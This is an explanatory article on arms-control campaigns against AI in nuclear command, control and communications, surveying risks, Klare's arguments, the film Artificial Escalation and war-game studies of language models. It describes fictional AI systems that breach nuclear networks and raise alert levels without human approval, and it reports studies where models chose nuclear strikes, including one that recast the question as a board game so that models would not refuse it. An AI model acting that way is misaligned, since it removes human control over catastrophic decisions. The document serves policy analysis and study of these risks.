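# The campaign by the Future of Life Institute and arms control groups against AI in nuclear command

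## Nuclear command systems, where AI could enter them, and who is campaigning

Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) consists of the sensors, computers, communication links, people and procedures that warn a country's leaders of a nuclear attack and carry their orders to its nuclear forces. The Future of Life Institute, the Arms Control Association and the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, all American non-profits, have warned since 2023 that artificial intelligence (AI) in these systems makes nuclear war by mistake more likely. No joint body runs their work, and their aims differ. Much of the argument over their warning is about which parts of NC3 would use AI and what kind of AI it would be.

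### From the first warning to the launch order

The United States controls more than 3,700 nuclear weapons through over 250 separate programs, sensors and pieces of equipment, according to Jon Wolfsthal and Oliver Stephenson's *Artificial Intelligence, and Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications* (2025). Their paper came out of a workshop at the Federation of American Scientists, a Washington think tank founded by Manhattan Project scientists in 1945. They describe the system's purpose as "always/never": the weapons must always be available to the president, or a legal successor, and must never go off without that person's authority. Other nuclear powers organise their systems differently and disclose less about them. In *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus*, Su, Wan and colleagues (2025) note that in China the term NC3 (nuclear command, control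 and communications) refers mainly to command software, while the American definition covers the whole infrastructure. The American chain is the best documented, so this section uses it to show roughly how a warning would be passed along.

Early warning is the first stage. Satellites with infrared sensors detect a launch, radars track the missile, and computers already do much of the processing. Agahi (2026), in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis*, an article for the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation (which is separate from the Arms Control Association), calls the existing technology semi-automated. The obvious use for AI at this stage is to classify signals. A model trained on recordings of past launches could compare a new signal with them and label it, perhaps faster than current software does.

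Officers then have to judge whether the attack is real, and they look for agreement between several independent sensors. AI could merge the sensor readings with intelligence, such as reports on the other side's nuclear readiness or submarine patrols. Austin Long, a former Joint Staff official now at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, discusses these possibilities in a paper in the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026). Long accepts that AI could raise a false alarm but thinks the added risk is modest compared with that of the semi-automated process already in use. He gives no error rates for either, however, and the experts at the roundtable for which he wrote thought that using AI to combine early-warning data might make an accidental error more likely. The wording on a screen also matters. Wolfsthal points out that the same event could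 appear as a green box reporting that a missile is being fuelled or a flashing red one announcing preparations for launch.

If the warning passes this scrutiny, it goes to the president, who confers with military and civilian advisers. The president has a binder of reference material, called the Nuclear Decision Handbook or "Black Book", and a set of plans the military has prepared in advance. The president may have very little time to decide. US policy keeps open the option of launching land-based missiles on warning, before the incoming warheads explode.

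A decision-support system is software that sorts information for a commander or proposes options but does not itself give the order. Long imagines it being introduced in small steps. A tablet could first show the contents of the Black Book, then link to other databases, then work out what the president was trying to find and supply it unasked, and finally recommend courses of action, with the arguments for and against each. Long thinks each step could be reasonable but would probably be riskier than the one before. Another problem, according to Wolfsthal, is that Congress often has a say in appointing or promoting the people who advise a president on nuclear use, but would have no such say over a machine adviser.

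Experts disagree about how risky it is to use AI in planning, the work of drawing up targets and options. Long considers this relatively safe, since machine learning already helps analysts sort the satellite images behind much US targeting. Participants in the federation's 2025 workshop put planning and targeting among the higher-risk uses, along with decision support. The two views are easier to reconcile if one separates peacetime planning, when people have months to check the output, from drafting new options quickly during a crisis. Long concedes that a quick supply of new options could create trouble for the person who has to choose.

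Once the president has decided, the order goes out as an Emergency Action Message by landline or radio. If an attack had knocked out some of the links, AI could find a working route. This is among the least disputed uses. The Future of Life Institute's literature survey, *Risks of Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Command, Control and Communications (NC3)* (2023), cites an analysis by the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a Washington non-profit, which identified better communications as a possible gain for stability but judged the effect of most other uses in NC3 to be uncertain or harmful. If a missile failed on launch, AI might also assign another to its target within moments. Long places this among the riskier uses, even if the software needed the same presidential authentication as a human operator. A system with authority to launch by itself would go further, and Long notes that both China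 and the United States have rejected this.

Much nuclear work happens outside this chain. Predicting part failures, managing spare parts and updating cryptographic keys are routine jobs with close civilian equivalents. Participants at the 2025 workshop agreed that using AI for these jobs carried little risk and might improve safety.

### Fixed rules, machine learning and language models

Automation in nuclear command is older than modern AI. In a fixed-rule system, programmers specify in advance what the computer does under each condition. The best-known nuclear example is Perimeter (Perimetr in Russian), which the Soviet Union built to guarantee retaliation if a first strike killed its leaders. Once someone had activated it and certain conditions held, it would enable a launch without further action by the leadership. Long attributes the design to Soviet politics. A government can protect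 its ability to retaliate by naming clear successors or by giving commanders authority in advance, and the United States did both at various times. The Soviet Union had neither an orderly succession nor much trust between civilians and the military, so it built the delegation of authority into Perimeter.

Perimeter did not use machine learning. It is evidence that a state that fears decapitation enough can hand over much of the launch decision to simple technology, and a rule that covered only "AI" might miss such a system. Long suggests that a leader with the same fear today might want a model that imitated the leader's own nuclear decisions, though nobody knows whether one could be built or how accurate it would be.

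In machine learning, by contrast, the programmer supplies examples and the model extracts patterns from them. This lets it handle images or signals that no one could describe in a list of rules, but it can also behave in ways its designers did not foresee. Wolfsthal and Stephenson list the familiar weaknesses: such models do worse when real conditions differ from the training data, an enemy can fool them with changes too slight for a person to notice, and an enemy who reaches the training data can corrupt it. Missile launches are fairly common and sensors record them, but nuclear crises are rare, so a model meant to give advice in one would have to learn largely from simulations, as the Future of Life Institute points out. This difference alone makes the case for machine learning much stronger in detection than in advice.

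Large language models, the technology behind ChatGPT and Claude, are machine learning systems that generate text. They could summarise intelligence, write training scenarios or draft options for a commander. They can also produce fluent but false statements, which a reader in a hurry could easily miss.

### Human control and the ways it can fail

Having a human in the loop means that a person must approve an action before the system carries it out. In its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the United States promised to keep a human in the loop for "all actions critical to informing and executing decisions ..." on starting or ending nuclear use. The word "informing" means the promise covers the warnings and advice that precede a launch order as well as the order itself, but the nuclear powers have never specified which actions count. Su and colleagues found no shared definition of human control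 among them.

Human approval is a weak safeguard if the person approving cannot disagree. Automation bias is people's tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it, especially under time pressure. Anthony Aguirre, the executive director of the Future of Life Institute, wrote about it for the 2025 workshop, beginning with the case of Stanislav Petrov. On 26 September 1983, Petrov was on duty at the command centre of Oko, the Soviet satellite warning system, when it reported several incoming American missiles. He judged the alarm false and did not report an attack to his superiors. Aguirre argues that this was hard and rare, and that officers facing a more capable system would find it harder. He acknowledges in a note that people can also distrust a system and ignore analysis that would have helped them.

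Strategic stability is a condition in which nuclear-armed states see no reason to use nuclear weapons first in a crisis. AI can weaken it even without being part of a launch system. If better software let one country find another's submarines and mobile launchers, the second country might fear losing its means of retaliation and feel pressure to use them early. Inadvertent escalation occurs when a conflict turns nuclear although no side set out to use nuclear weapons. It can result from entanglement, in which nuclear and conventional forces share sensors and communication links, so that an attack on one can look like an attack on the other. It can also result from time compression, in which leaders have fewer minutes between the first warning and the last moment to respond.

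Su and colleagues recount that during the May 2025 conflict with Pakistan, India fired BrahMos cruise missiles, which use AI-based guidance and target recognition, and that one strike hit an air base near Pakistan's nuclear command centres. An adviser to Pakistan's prime minister later said that the country had 30 to 45 seconds to work out whether an incoming missile carried a nuclear warhead. The AI was in a conventional weapon, so a ban confined to nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) would not have covered it.

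### What is known about AI in nuclear forces

The United States has used limited forms of AI in its nuclear forces for years. Participants in the Federation of American Scientists' workshop in February 2025 said that it used rule-based systems in several parts of them, for example to combine data from different command centres for early warning, and was probably exploring machine learning. They could not tell whether it was considering generative AI. They also thought that much of the equipment was too old to support modern AI immediately, which left time to set limits before the modernisation was complete.

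Official statements have since become more favorable to AI. In March 2026 the head of US Strategic Command told Congress that "AI and ML [machine learning] are now integral to USSTRATCOM's mission". Daryl Kimball, executive director of the Arms Control Association, quoted the remark that July in his speech *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (2026). The remark does not show that AI is used in the launch process, because the command's mission is wider than nuclear launch. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) explains that the command exists to deter "strategic attack", a term that includes some non-nuclear attacks. The commander spoke of interpreting large streams of data and did not say which functions the software served. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *It is now 85 seconds to midnight* (2026) reported another statement from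 the command's head, that a human would always make the final decision but that AI might conceivably form part of decision-support systems for nuclear weapons.

Some projects are far more mundane. In August 2026 the US Air Force was looking for a single AI interface to Minuteman III missile maintenance records held in some 60 disconnected systems, according to TechRadar's *Why the US Air Force wants AI to help manage its aging nuclear missiles* (2026). A month later, the Nuclear Threat Initiative warned in *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* that integration had begun before the safeguards were ready, and called on every nuclear-armed country to review its systems.

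The clearest public evidence on Russia is a December 2024 interview with Sergei Karakaev, the commander of the Strategic Rocket Forces. He said that replacing a human in the decision to use nuclear weapons was "currently impractical", which leaves open the possibility of doing so later. He added that his forces were introducing AI to automate some routine operations and had not yet fully studied it. Russia has also reportedly been developing Poseidon, a nuclear-armed underwater drone that would steer itself, although Su and colleagues knew of no autonomous nuclear weapon in service anywhere in October 2025.

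China publishes even less. It is building a layered warning network of satellites and several types of radar, and US officials suspect that it wants the ability to launch before enemy warheads land. Su and colleagues found no direct evidence of AI in that effort. Specialists at the 2025 workshop believed that the Chinese military was moving towards what it calls intelligent warfare, under an increasingly centralised command, but they stressed that they had little public information.

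All three countries keep secret the design of their warning software, the rules by which it raises an alarm, and its current rate of false alarms. Outsiders can establish that at least the United States and Russia have AI somewhere in their nuclear enterprises, but this secrecy means they can seldom tell how close it is to a launch decision. It may also lead each country to assume the worst about its rivals' systems and prepare for that.

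### The three organisations

The Future of Life Institute works on large-scale dangers from powerful technologies, especially AI. It publishes its views for policymakers and the general public, and it also makes grants. On nuclear command, it has produced policy papers, paid for expert meetings and made a short fictional film, *Artificial Escalation*.

The Arms Control Association, active since 1971, is a nonpartisan membership organisation in Washington that tries to build public support for arms control. It mainly addresses officials, legislators, diplomats and specialists, through its journal *Arms Control Today*, research reports, briefings and speeches. It presented its argument about AI and accidental nuclear war in a 2023 report by Michael Klare.

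The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists describes itself as a media organisation at its core. It runs a free website and publishes a magazine every two months, covering nuclear risk, climate change and disruptive technologies for the public, policymakers and scientists. More than half of its website's visitors come from outside the United States, and half are under 35. Its most famous product is the Doomsday Clock, an annual judgement of how close humanity is to catastrophe.

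These groups are loosely linked. The Bulletin published the institute's film. The institute also funded two Federation of American Scientists meetings on AI and nuclear weapons, one in February 2025 with 30 participants and one in February 2026 with more than 60. Aguirre contributed his paper on automation bias to the first meeting.

The groups ask for different kinds of measures. The institute's 2023 survey lists possible bans on fully autonomous systems and automatic retaliation, strict regulation of AI in early warning and decision support, and milder steps such as hotlines and talks between nuclear powers. It presents these as other people's proposals and expressly not as the institute's own policy. *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026), an article in the Arms Control Association's journal, emphasizes security agreements that would turn the principle of human control into working safeguards.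 The Bulletin's board warned in January 2026 against relying too heavily on systems whose reasoning nobody can inspect, but it offered no rule specific to nuclear command. Experts at a 2026 roundtable held by the Federation of American Scientists, which the institute has funded, wanted clear limits on AI in launch decisions. They reached no common view on whether AI would make nuclear forces safer or, as the institute fears, more dangerous.

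## The Arms Control Association's argument that automation raises the risk of accidental nuclear war

The Arms Control Association makes its case most fully in Michael Klare's *Assessing the Dangers* (2023), which covers autonomous weapons, hypersonic missiles, cyberweapons and automated command systems. Klare, a retired professor of peace and world security studies, adapted its chapters from articles he had written for the association's journal since 2018. He fears that any of these technologies could lead a government to use nuclear weapons by accident, to misread an attack and respond with them, or to use them earlier than it otherwise would.

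In the fifth chapter, on nuclear command, Klare argues that increasingly fast weapons and cyberattacks leave leaders less time to decide. Armed forces turn to AI to cope with the time pressure and the volume of sensor data. They build it for conventional war first, then connect the conventional network to the nuclear one. Klare accepts that no American plan resembles the rogue computers of *WarGames* or *The Terminator*, and that people may keep the final authority to launch. But he worries that software will have assessed the enemy's moves and narrowed down the responses before they decide.

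### Why leaders may have less time

According to Klare, the designers of the existing American system expected leaders to have up to 30 minutes' warning of an intercontinental missile attack. He credits this time with preventing a catastrophe during the Cold War, when there were many false warnings. Some newer missiles, he writes, could arrive in as little as five minutes.

He links the change to hypersonic speed, which is more than five times the speed of sound (Mach 5). But intercontinental missiles are hypersonic too, as he acknowledges elsewhere, and a rough calculation suggests they are faster than many of the new weapons. Mach 5 at high altitude is about 90 kilometres a minute. The table below applies this conversion to two American weapons, using the speeds and ranges that Klare's colleague Shannon Bugos compiled for the report.

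| Missile | Speed (km per minute) | Distance (km) | Flight time (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intercontinental ballistic missile | 333 on average | 10,000 | 30 |
| Army Long-Range Hypersonic Weapon, at Mach 5 | 90 | 2,775 | 31 |
| Air-Launched Rapid Response Weapon, at Mach 6.5–8 | 117–144 | 1,600 | 11–14 |
| Any missile at Mach 5–8, fired from close by | 90–144 | 450–720 | 5 |

Mach 5 is the minimum speed of the Army weapon, which probably flies faster. Even so, a missile at these speeds can reach its target within five minutes only if it is launched from a few hundred kilometres away. Launch distance therefore explains most of the gap. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987 banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres, until the United States withdrew in 2019 and Russia followed. Limiting where countries base such missiles would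 probably restore more warning time than limiting their speed.

Hypersonic gliders do shorten the warning in another way. They fly below the view of radars that detect ballistic missiles, and they can manoeuvre, which hides their destination. Infrared satellites should still detect the booster rocket. The five-minute figure is a poor guide to an attack on the American mainland from Russian or Chinese soil, which would still take around half an hour. It better fits a regional war in which Russian, Chinese or American bases are close to enemy launchers.

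Cyberattacks can take effect faster than any missile and could cut commanders off from their sensors and forces. They are more dangerous when nuclear and conventional systems are entangled, which Klare attributes to cost and convenience. An attack meant only for conventional forces could then look like the start of a nuclear strike, even if no AI were involved. Klare's *Cyber Battles, Nuclear Outcomes?* (2019) points out that the 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review classed a cyberattack on nuclear command as a "non-nuclear strategic attack".

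### The case for an automated response

Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin drew the opposite conclusion from time compression. In a 2019 article for the website War on the Rocks, they argued that American leaders might not be able to react quickly enough to an attack. They proposed considering an AI system that would detect the attack, choose from responses decided in advance and direct the nuclear forces.

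Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, who then ran the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, rejected this at a conference that September, after Klare asked him about AI in nuclear command. "I read that," he said of the article. "And my immediate answer is, 'No. We do not.'" Shanahan wanted AI almost everywhere else in the armed forces. He urged caution here because the technology was immature and because using nuclear weapons was "the ultimate human decision", an objection that better technology could not remove. War on the Rocks also published a reply in which critics called the proposal "a recipe for disaster", though they expected AI to be central to future warning in some form.

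The proposal's weakest assumption is that retaliation has to be fast. Missile submarines at sea could survive a first strike and retaliate hours later if someone with authority was alive and could reach them. A government can work on that problem with a clear line of succession and sturdier communications, without letting a machine decide whether to retaliate.

A state might also want an automated launch system to make its threats more believable. One nuclear power cannot easily threaten another with a nuclear attack, because carrying out the threat would invite its own destruction, but that prospect would not deter a computer. Joshua Schwartz and Michael Horowitz tested this idea in *Delegating Destruction* (2026). Their participants read about a Russian invasion of Estonia in 2030, in which Vladimir Putin threatens a nuclear strike if NATO uses missiles or aircraft against his troops. Putin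 decides whether to carry out the threat in one version, while in the other an AI system launches automatically when Russia's warning sensors detect a NATO attack.

In the first experiment, with 800 British citizens, those who read the automated version put the chance of Russian nuclear use about 12 percentage points higher than those who read the other version. Among them, 20% strongly opposed defying Putin, compared with 10.9% of the other group. In a second experiment, with about 1,060 people and less stark wording, participants again found the automated threat more credible, but its effect on their willingness to back down was not statistically significant. In the third, 117 members of the British Parliament read both versions. They were about nine percentage points less likely to support defying the automated threat, but put the chance of nuclear use at roughly 39% in both cases.

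In *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (August 2026), Schwartz and Horowitz summarised this work as showing that automated threats were more credible and made people more willing to back down. The politicians' answers support only the claim about backing down. Participants were also told that Western intelligence had confirmed the system was switched on, which removed a large source of doubt. A real government would have to convince its rivals that it was not bluffing.

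The two researchers oppose building such systems, but their results pose a problem for Klare's strategy. He hopes that governments will hold back once they understand the danger. A state that wants to coerce its neighbours may instead want such a system because it is dangerous.

### Whether the conventional and nuclear networks are merging

Klare's evidence that automation will spread to nuclear command comes mostly from Joint All-Domain Command and Control (JADC2), a Pentagon effort to connect the sensors and weapons of all the armed services. Its software would first condense sensor data for commanders and later recommend what to do. In a September 2020 test that involved no nuclear forces, AI-powered processors interpreted data on incoming threats, selected responses and directed a howitzer to fire at a mock cruise missile.

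Klare bases the link between JADC2 and nuclear forces on statements by two senior officers. In 2020 General John Hyten, then vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said that NC3, the nuclear command system, "will operate in significant elements of JADC2". In March 2022 Admiral Charles Richard, the head of US Strategic Command, told senators that part of JADC2 was for nuclear command and that the two systems had to overlap "to a great extent". Klare infers that data on conventional fighting might one day flow automatically into nuclear warning systems and push them towards a higher alert.

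His original article, *‘Skynet’ Revisited* (2020), said this would happen. The 2023 version calls it possible, which fits the evidence better. The officers were describing shared infrastructure, and Hyten added that some nuclear elements would have to stay separate. Neither said that AI would judge whether a nuclear attack was under way.

Because of a misprint, the 2023 text says that the 2018 Nuclear Posture Review named more automation as a specific objective of the NC3 overhaul. Klare wrote in 2020 that it did not, and the next sentence in both versions makes sense only with the "not". The Pentagon did list better decision-support technology among its aims.

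JADC2 has since developed unevenly. The Pentagon renamed it CJADC2 in 2023, adding "Combined" to signal that American forces fight alongside allies, as Demarest (2023) reported in *Why ‘JADC2′ needs yet another ‘C,’ according to Pentagon officials*. In February 2024 the department announced a "minimum viable" version. Congress's audit agency, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), described CJADC2 in *Defense Command and Control* (2025) as a way of using data rather than a system in itself. It found that six years after the effort began, the services were still pursuing their projects largely in isolation.

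The Maven Smart System, a commercial product made by the software company Palantir, now fills some of the gap. It combines data from many sources and uses AI to help manage targets and plan operations. DefenseScoop (2026) reported that the Pentagon had raised the ceiling on its Maven contract from $480 million to nearly $1.3 billion, and in March 2026 made Maven an official programme with its own funding. By September, Maven had replaced "six, eight, ten" older systems, according to Defense One's *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app* (2026), and every combatant command was using it. Those commands include Strategic Command, which is responsible for nuclear forces.

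That puts AI closer to nuclear officers than it was when Klare wrote, but it does not show that Maven feeds into nuclear warning or launch decisions. In January 2026, a paper from the Federation of American Scientists (2026) still listed aligning NC3 with CJADC2 among the difficulties of modernisation.

### Errors, deception and missing data

Klare gives several reasons to distrust AI even in an advisory role. He cites familiar weaknesses of machine learning, such as unexplained errors and vulnerability to deception, and warns that hackers may get into any network and that software lacks a sense of context. If enemy troops suddenly move, an analyst can consider whether the political situation makes an attack likely or whether this is an ordinary rotation, but Klare thinks a machine may treat the movement as a sign of attack.

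He offers no evidence for that last claim, and it is not true of machines in general. Designers choose how much evidence a warning system needs before it raises an alarm. Lowering that threshold reduces the risk of missing a real attack but produces more false alarms.

Klare also points to the lack of real nuclear crises to learn from and says war games cannot reliably predict how leaders would behave. He quotes analysts at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, who wrote in 2019 that there is "zero actual data" on what reliably indicates an imminent pre-emptive nuclear attack. Their point extends the objection to software meant to predict an attack before it starts, but not to the detection of missiles already in flight.

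The case for AI is strongest in early warning. In *What happens if AI goes nuclear?* (2025), an article for the London think tank Chatham House, Marion Messmer argues that AI could recognise patterns faster than people and give leaders more time to decide and de-escalate. She also warns that a false alarm from a system nobody can explain could be devastating, and that a model trained on peacetime data may misread a crisis. Klare's 2020 article mentioned the claim that AI could tell false warnings from real ones. The 2023 version omits this claim, although it is probably the best counterargument.

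Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of a real attack is one in a million each day and that the system raises a false alarm once every thousand days. Only about one alarm in a thousand would then be real. If AI made false alarms ten times rarer, they would come about every 27 years instead of every three. That would be a real gain in safety, but about 99% of alarms would still be false, and the officers on duty would have almost no experience of the system being wrong.

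### Automation bias and the Petrov case

Klare considers automation bias as serious as the technical faults. A president with minutes to decide might accept a computer's advice to retaliate and not consider the alternatives. His main example of someone who did not defer to a machine is Petrov in 1983.

Messmer recounts that Petrov doubted the warning because it showed only five missiles, an implausibly small first strike, and because he knew the system was new and relatively untested. The system had mistaken sunlight on clouds for missiles. In a 2010 interview quoted by the Council on Foreign Relations, Petrov gave a broader explanation: "We are wiser than the computers. We created them."

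Klare concludes that machines cannot have such doubts. Programmers could make a system treat a five-missile attack as suspicious, but only if they had thought of it beforehand. Petrov's reasons also support Aguirre's view that officers would find a more capable system harder to overrule. If the screen had shown hundreds of missiles, or the system had worked well for 20 years, a sensible officer might have believed it. We also cannot infer from one famous case how often people overrule a faulty machine.

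Klare bases the general claim on a 2018 study by the RAND Corporation, a research organisation, which predicted that commanders would probably trust an AI's suggestions at least as much as a human adviser's. Horowitz and Lauren Kahn later tested automation bias in an experiment in which 9,000 adults in nine countries received advice while identifying objects in a military setting. People who knew least about AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those with a little knowledge relied on it too much, and the bias levelled off among those who knew most. This suggests that training could reduce the problem, although members of the public answering a survey are under far less pressure than commanders responding to a missile warning.

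People may also act differently when using machines from how they talk about them. In Schwartz and Horowitz's first experiment, the public thought an accidental launch was over 13 percentage points more likely under the automated system, while the members of Parliament saw no significant difference. Military experience offers some support for Klare's argument. The American Patriot air defence system shot down several friendly aircraft in 2003, even though it had human operators.

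### Flash war

The last danger Klare describes is a "flash war," an idea he takes from Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security. It arises when several countries automate without telling one another how their systems work. One country's software mistakes a rival's movements for preparation for an attack and orders preparations of its own. The rival's software detects those and does the same, and the two sides escalate faster than anyone can intervene. The idea is modeled on the "flash crash" of May 2010, when automated trading helped wipe about a trillion dollars off the American stock market within minutes.

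This could happen at machine speed only if the software could change the alert level or move forces without approval. No nuclear power is publicly known to have given AI that authority over its nuclear forces. If officers had to approve each step, the spiral could still occur, but it would be slower and would depend on whether they questioned the software's output.

Stock exchanges responded to the crash with circuit breakers that halt trading when prices move too sharply. Scharre wants an equivalent in military systems, so that no machine can take an extreme step without authenticated human approval. The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which advised the US government until 2021, similarly suggested that countries agree on "automated escalation tripwires". The comparison with markets is limited because an exchange can stop everyone trading at once, whereas a country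 that pauses its own forces has no guarantee that its enemy will do the same.

### Klare's remedies

Klare wants each major power to ensure that people keep ultimate control over launches and to discuss the risks with its rivals, but he does not call for a ban on all AI in nuclear command. His sixth chapter sets out measures for all four technologies, starting with the measures that require the least trust.

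The first is to educate officials and the public, for instance through congressional hearings. The second is to hold unofficial meetings between scientists and arms control experts from rival countries, known as Track 2 diplomacy, which former officials can later join. The Pugwash Conferences, an international network of scientists, held such a meeting on hypersonic weapons in Geneva in 2019. Governments can also act alone, by separating their nuclear and conventional command systems or by requiring senior approval for risky cyber operations.

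Official talks are harder. The United States and Russia agreed in September 2021 to set up a working group on technologies with strategic effects, but President Biden suspended the dialogue after Russia invaded Ukraine, and the group had not met when Klare's report came out. He hopes such talks will eventually lead to agreements, beginning with a joint pledge not to launch cyberattacks on one another's nuclear command systems. Binding treaties could follow, including one that would place "strict limitations" on automated systems able to inform or initiate major battlefield decisions.

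Separating the networks looks like the most useful early step, since it addresses entanglement directly and doesn't require other countries to agree. But it would be expensive and conflicts with the Pentagon's plans to connect the networks. A promise of human control would cost less, but it does little about automation bias.

Limits on decision-support systems would address that problem, but Klare does not specify which functions they would forbid or how anyone would verify compliance. For the cyber pledge, he uses a proposal from James Acton, a nuclear policy expert at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, under which each country would monitor its own networks and could retaliate if it caught an intruder. That would not work for decision-support software, because a country runs it inside its own command posts, where rivals cannot see it.

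## How the film Artificial Escalation and the Doomsday Clock put the case to the public

Klare wrote mainly for officials and specialists. In July 2023, the Future of Life Institute released *Artificial Escalation*, a film made for it by Space Film & VFX, which brought a similar warning to the general public. It shows the United States and China stumbling into nuclear war in 2032. The Doomsday Clock is far better known than the film, but AI is only one of many dangers considered by the people who set it.

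### The plot of the film

On its web page for the film, the Future of Life Institute warns that AI is unreliable, that it leaves people less time to think, and that governments in an arms race may adopt it before testing it properly. The institute also published a backstory with a detailed timeline of the events.

The scenario begins with an arms race in 2027, when a fictional company sells the Pentagon an AI system called TLDR. The system analyses data and advises commanders within JADC2, the Pentagon's real networking effort. The company trains TLDR in simulations until its advice closely matches that of human experts. It does well in several minor incidents, and China builds something similar. Meanwhile, the United States gives Taiwan cruise missiles that could carry nuclear warheads, and China abandons its promise not to use nuclear weapons first.

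In Artificial Escalation, a Chinese drone malfunctions at 2:18 a.m. US Mountain Time on 26 October 2032 and strays into Taiwanese airspace. Taiwan's commanders shoot it down, choosing from options that TLDR offers them. China responds by testing an AI hacking program on Taiwan's network, unaware that the network connects to American nuclear command. The program's designers discouraged it from entering nuclear systems but did not make this impossible, and it gets in by sending a fax to a machine in Nebraska. The break-in illustrates the first danger the institute names, that an AI system may behave in ways its makers did not foresee.

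The commanders then have little time to think. Within about half a minute, American and Chinese monitoring systems detect each other's preparations and raise the alert level on their own sides. TLDR needs no human approval to do this. China's automated defences flood American networks with false data unlike anything TLDR was trained on. TLDR recommends DEFCON 2, one step below the highest state of military readiness, and the officers agree with little argument. Minutes later, Chinese commanders accept their own system's advice to move underwater drones closer to American missile submarines. One drone self-destructs to avoid capture and sinks the USS Nebraska.

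The pace then slows, and the National Security Council debates for about 25 minutes before the president approves a cyberattack that disables 176 Chinese warheads. Taiwan believes that a war has begun and fires 34 conventional cruise missiles at Chinese bases. China cannot tell whether they are nuclear, concludes that an American first strike is under way, and launches its remaining 376 land-based warheads about an hour and a half after the drone went astray. The United States retaliates, and nearly eight billion people are left to starve. The film's web page gives a lower estimate, that a nuclear winter could kill two in three people.

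In the backstory, machines raise the alarm, but people approve the attack on China's warheads and fire the cruise missiles. No AI system recommends or orders a nuclear launch. The cruise missiles take 30 to 90 minutes to reach their targets, which would have been ample time to explain that they were conventional if the two governments had a line of communication they trusted. A working hotline, or inspections of the missiles in Taiwan, might have prevented the war even with all the AI still in place. The plot therefore supports the warning about entanglement at least as well as the warning about speed.

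### What the film's makers said, and whom they reached

Klare treats AI mainly as a response to faster weapons, whereas in the film AI itself speeds up the crisis. Both governments in the film adopt AI to give their commanders more time, but end up giving them less. Anthony Aguirre, Emilia Javorsky and Max Tegmark of the institute explained the idea in "Artificial Escalation", an article in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that accompanied the film. If fast missiles create the demand for AI, limiting missiles would reduce that demand, but if AI creates the speed, governments would also have to limit AI.

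The article mainly warns that people may willingly give up control while believing they still have it. It quotes Lowther and McGiffin's 2019 proposal for an automated response as evidence that the danger is real, but does not mention that Shanahan had publicly rejected the proposal.

Tegmark, a physicist and co-founder of the institute, told TIME that the film was meant to show how AI could drive escalation faster than people can assess events, signal their intentions and back down. Asked whether military guardrails could prevent this, he replied that the United States opposed a treaty that would impose them on its adversaries, and that guardrails would do nothing about hacking or false information. His claim about hacking goes too far, since separating nuclear from conventional networks, as Klare suggests, would give hackers fewer ways in.

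There is little evidence of how many people watched the film or whether it changed anyone's mind. The Future of Life Institute promoted it in its *Hollywood Talks AI*, a newsletter with more than 29,000 subscribers, and the Bulletin ran the article the day before the UN Security Council's first meeting on AI. TIME gave Tegmark a large platform, but only two of its eight questions concerned the film or military AI.

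### Language models in simulated nuclear crises

The film's premise is that AI advisers would make a crisis worse. Researchers have tested a version of this idea by asking large language models to lead or advise countries in imaginary crises. In 2024, Rivera and colleagues found that most of the models they tried escalated, in rare cases to nuclear use, and Lamparth and colleagues found that models could be more aggressive than human experts. Those models are now obsolete, but newer ones have produced some similar results.

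For *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash lead two fictional nuclear superpowers in 21 games. On each turn, both models assessed the situation, predicted the other's move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. Their options ran from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Models used tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for military targets in the disputed area, in 95% of the games. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession.

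The models' actions reached all-out nuclear war three times. Gemini chose it once. In the other two cases, GPT-5.2 chose a less extreme action, which a rule simulating accidents raised to the maximum. The scoring also rewarded escalation, because the side that acted more forcefully gained territory and a large enough lead won the game.

Payne's most relevant finding for the film is that GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. Payne cautions that only particular scenarios had deadlines, so other features of those scenarios may explain part of the change. There were also signs of the spiral in the film, since opponents de-escalated after only a quarter of the nuclear moves, a category that includes threats.

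Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, gave nine models a single decision. Each advised a nuclear-armed country in the final round of a game against an opponent without nuclear weapons. Launching guaranteed victory and carried no risk of retaliation. Touchent told the models that their leaders expected to win, and never mentioned civilians. Touchent presented the task as a board game because several models refused to answer direct questions about using nuclear weapons. The table shows how often they launched with an English prompt, based on 30 runs per result.

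| Model | Country is losing | Sides are even | Country is winning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 10% | 33% | 7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 97% | 93% | 40% |
| Gemini Flash 3 | 93% | 88% | 79% |
| Gemini Pro 3.1 | 100% | 100% | 53% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 100% | 83% | 100% |
| GPT-5.2, Mistral Large 3 and Qwen3-Max | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Small changes to the prompt had large effects on some models. When the sides were even, a Japanese prompt cut Claude Sonnet's launch rate from 93% to 17%. When the model's country was winning, an added instruction to reason in English raised the rate from 40% to 93%.

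A much larger study, *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), found far less nuclear use. Its team, from the Washington think tank the Center for Strategic and International Studies and the AI company Scale AI, collected about 380,000 answers from eight models on several areas of nuclear policy. In 76 crisis scenarios, the models could choose not to escalate, or to threaten or use conventional or nuclear force. Each model used nuclear force in under 2% of its answers but threatened it in 8% to 22%.

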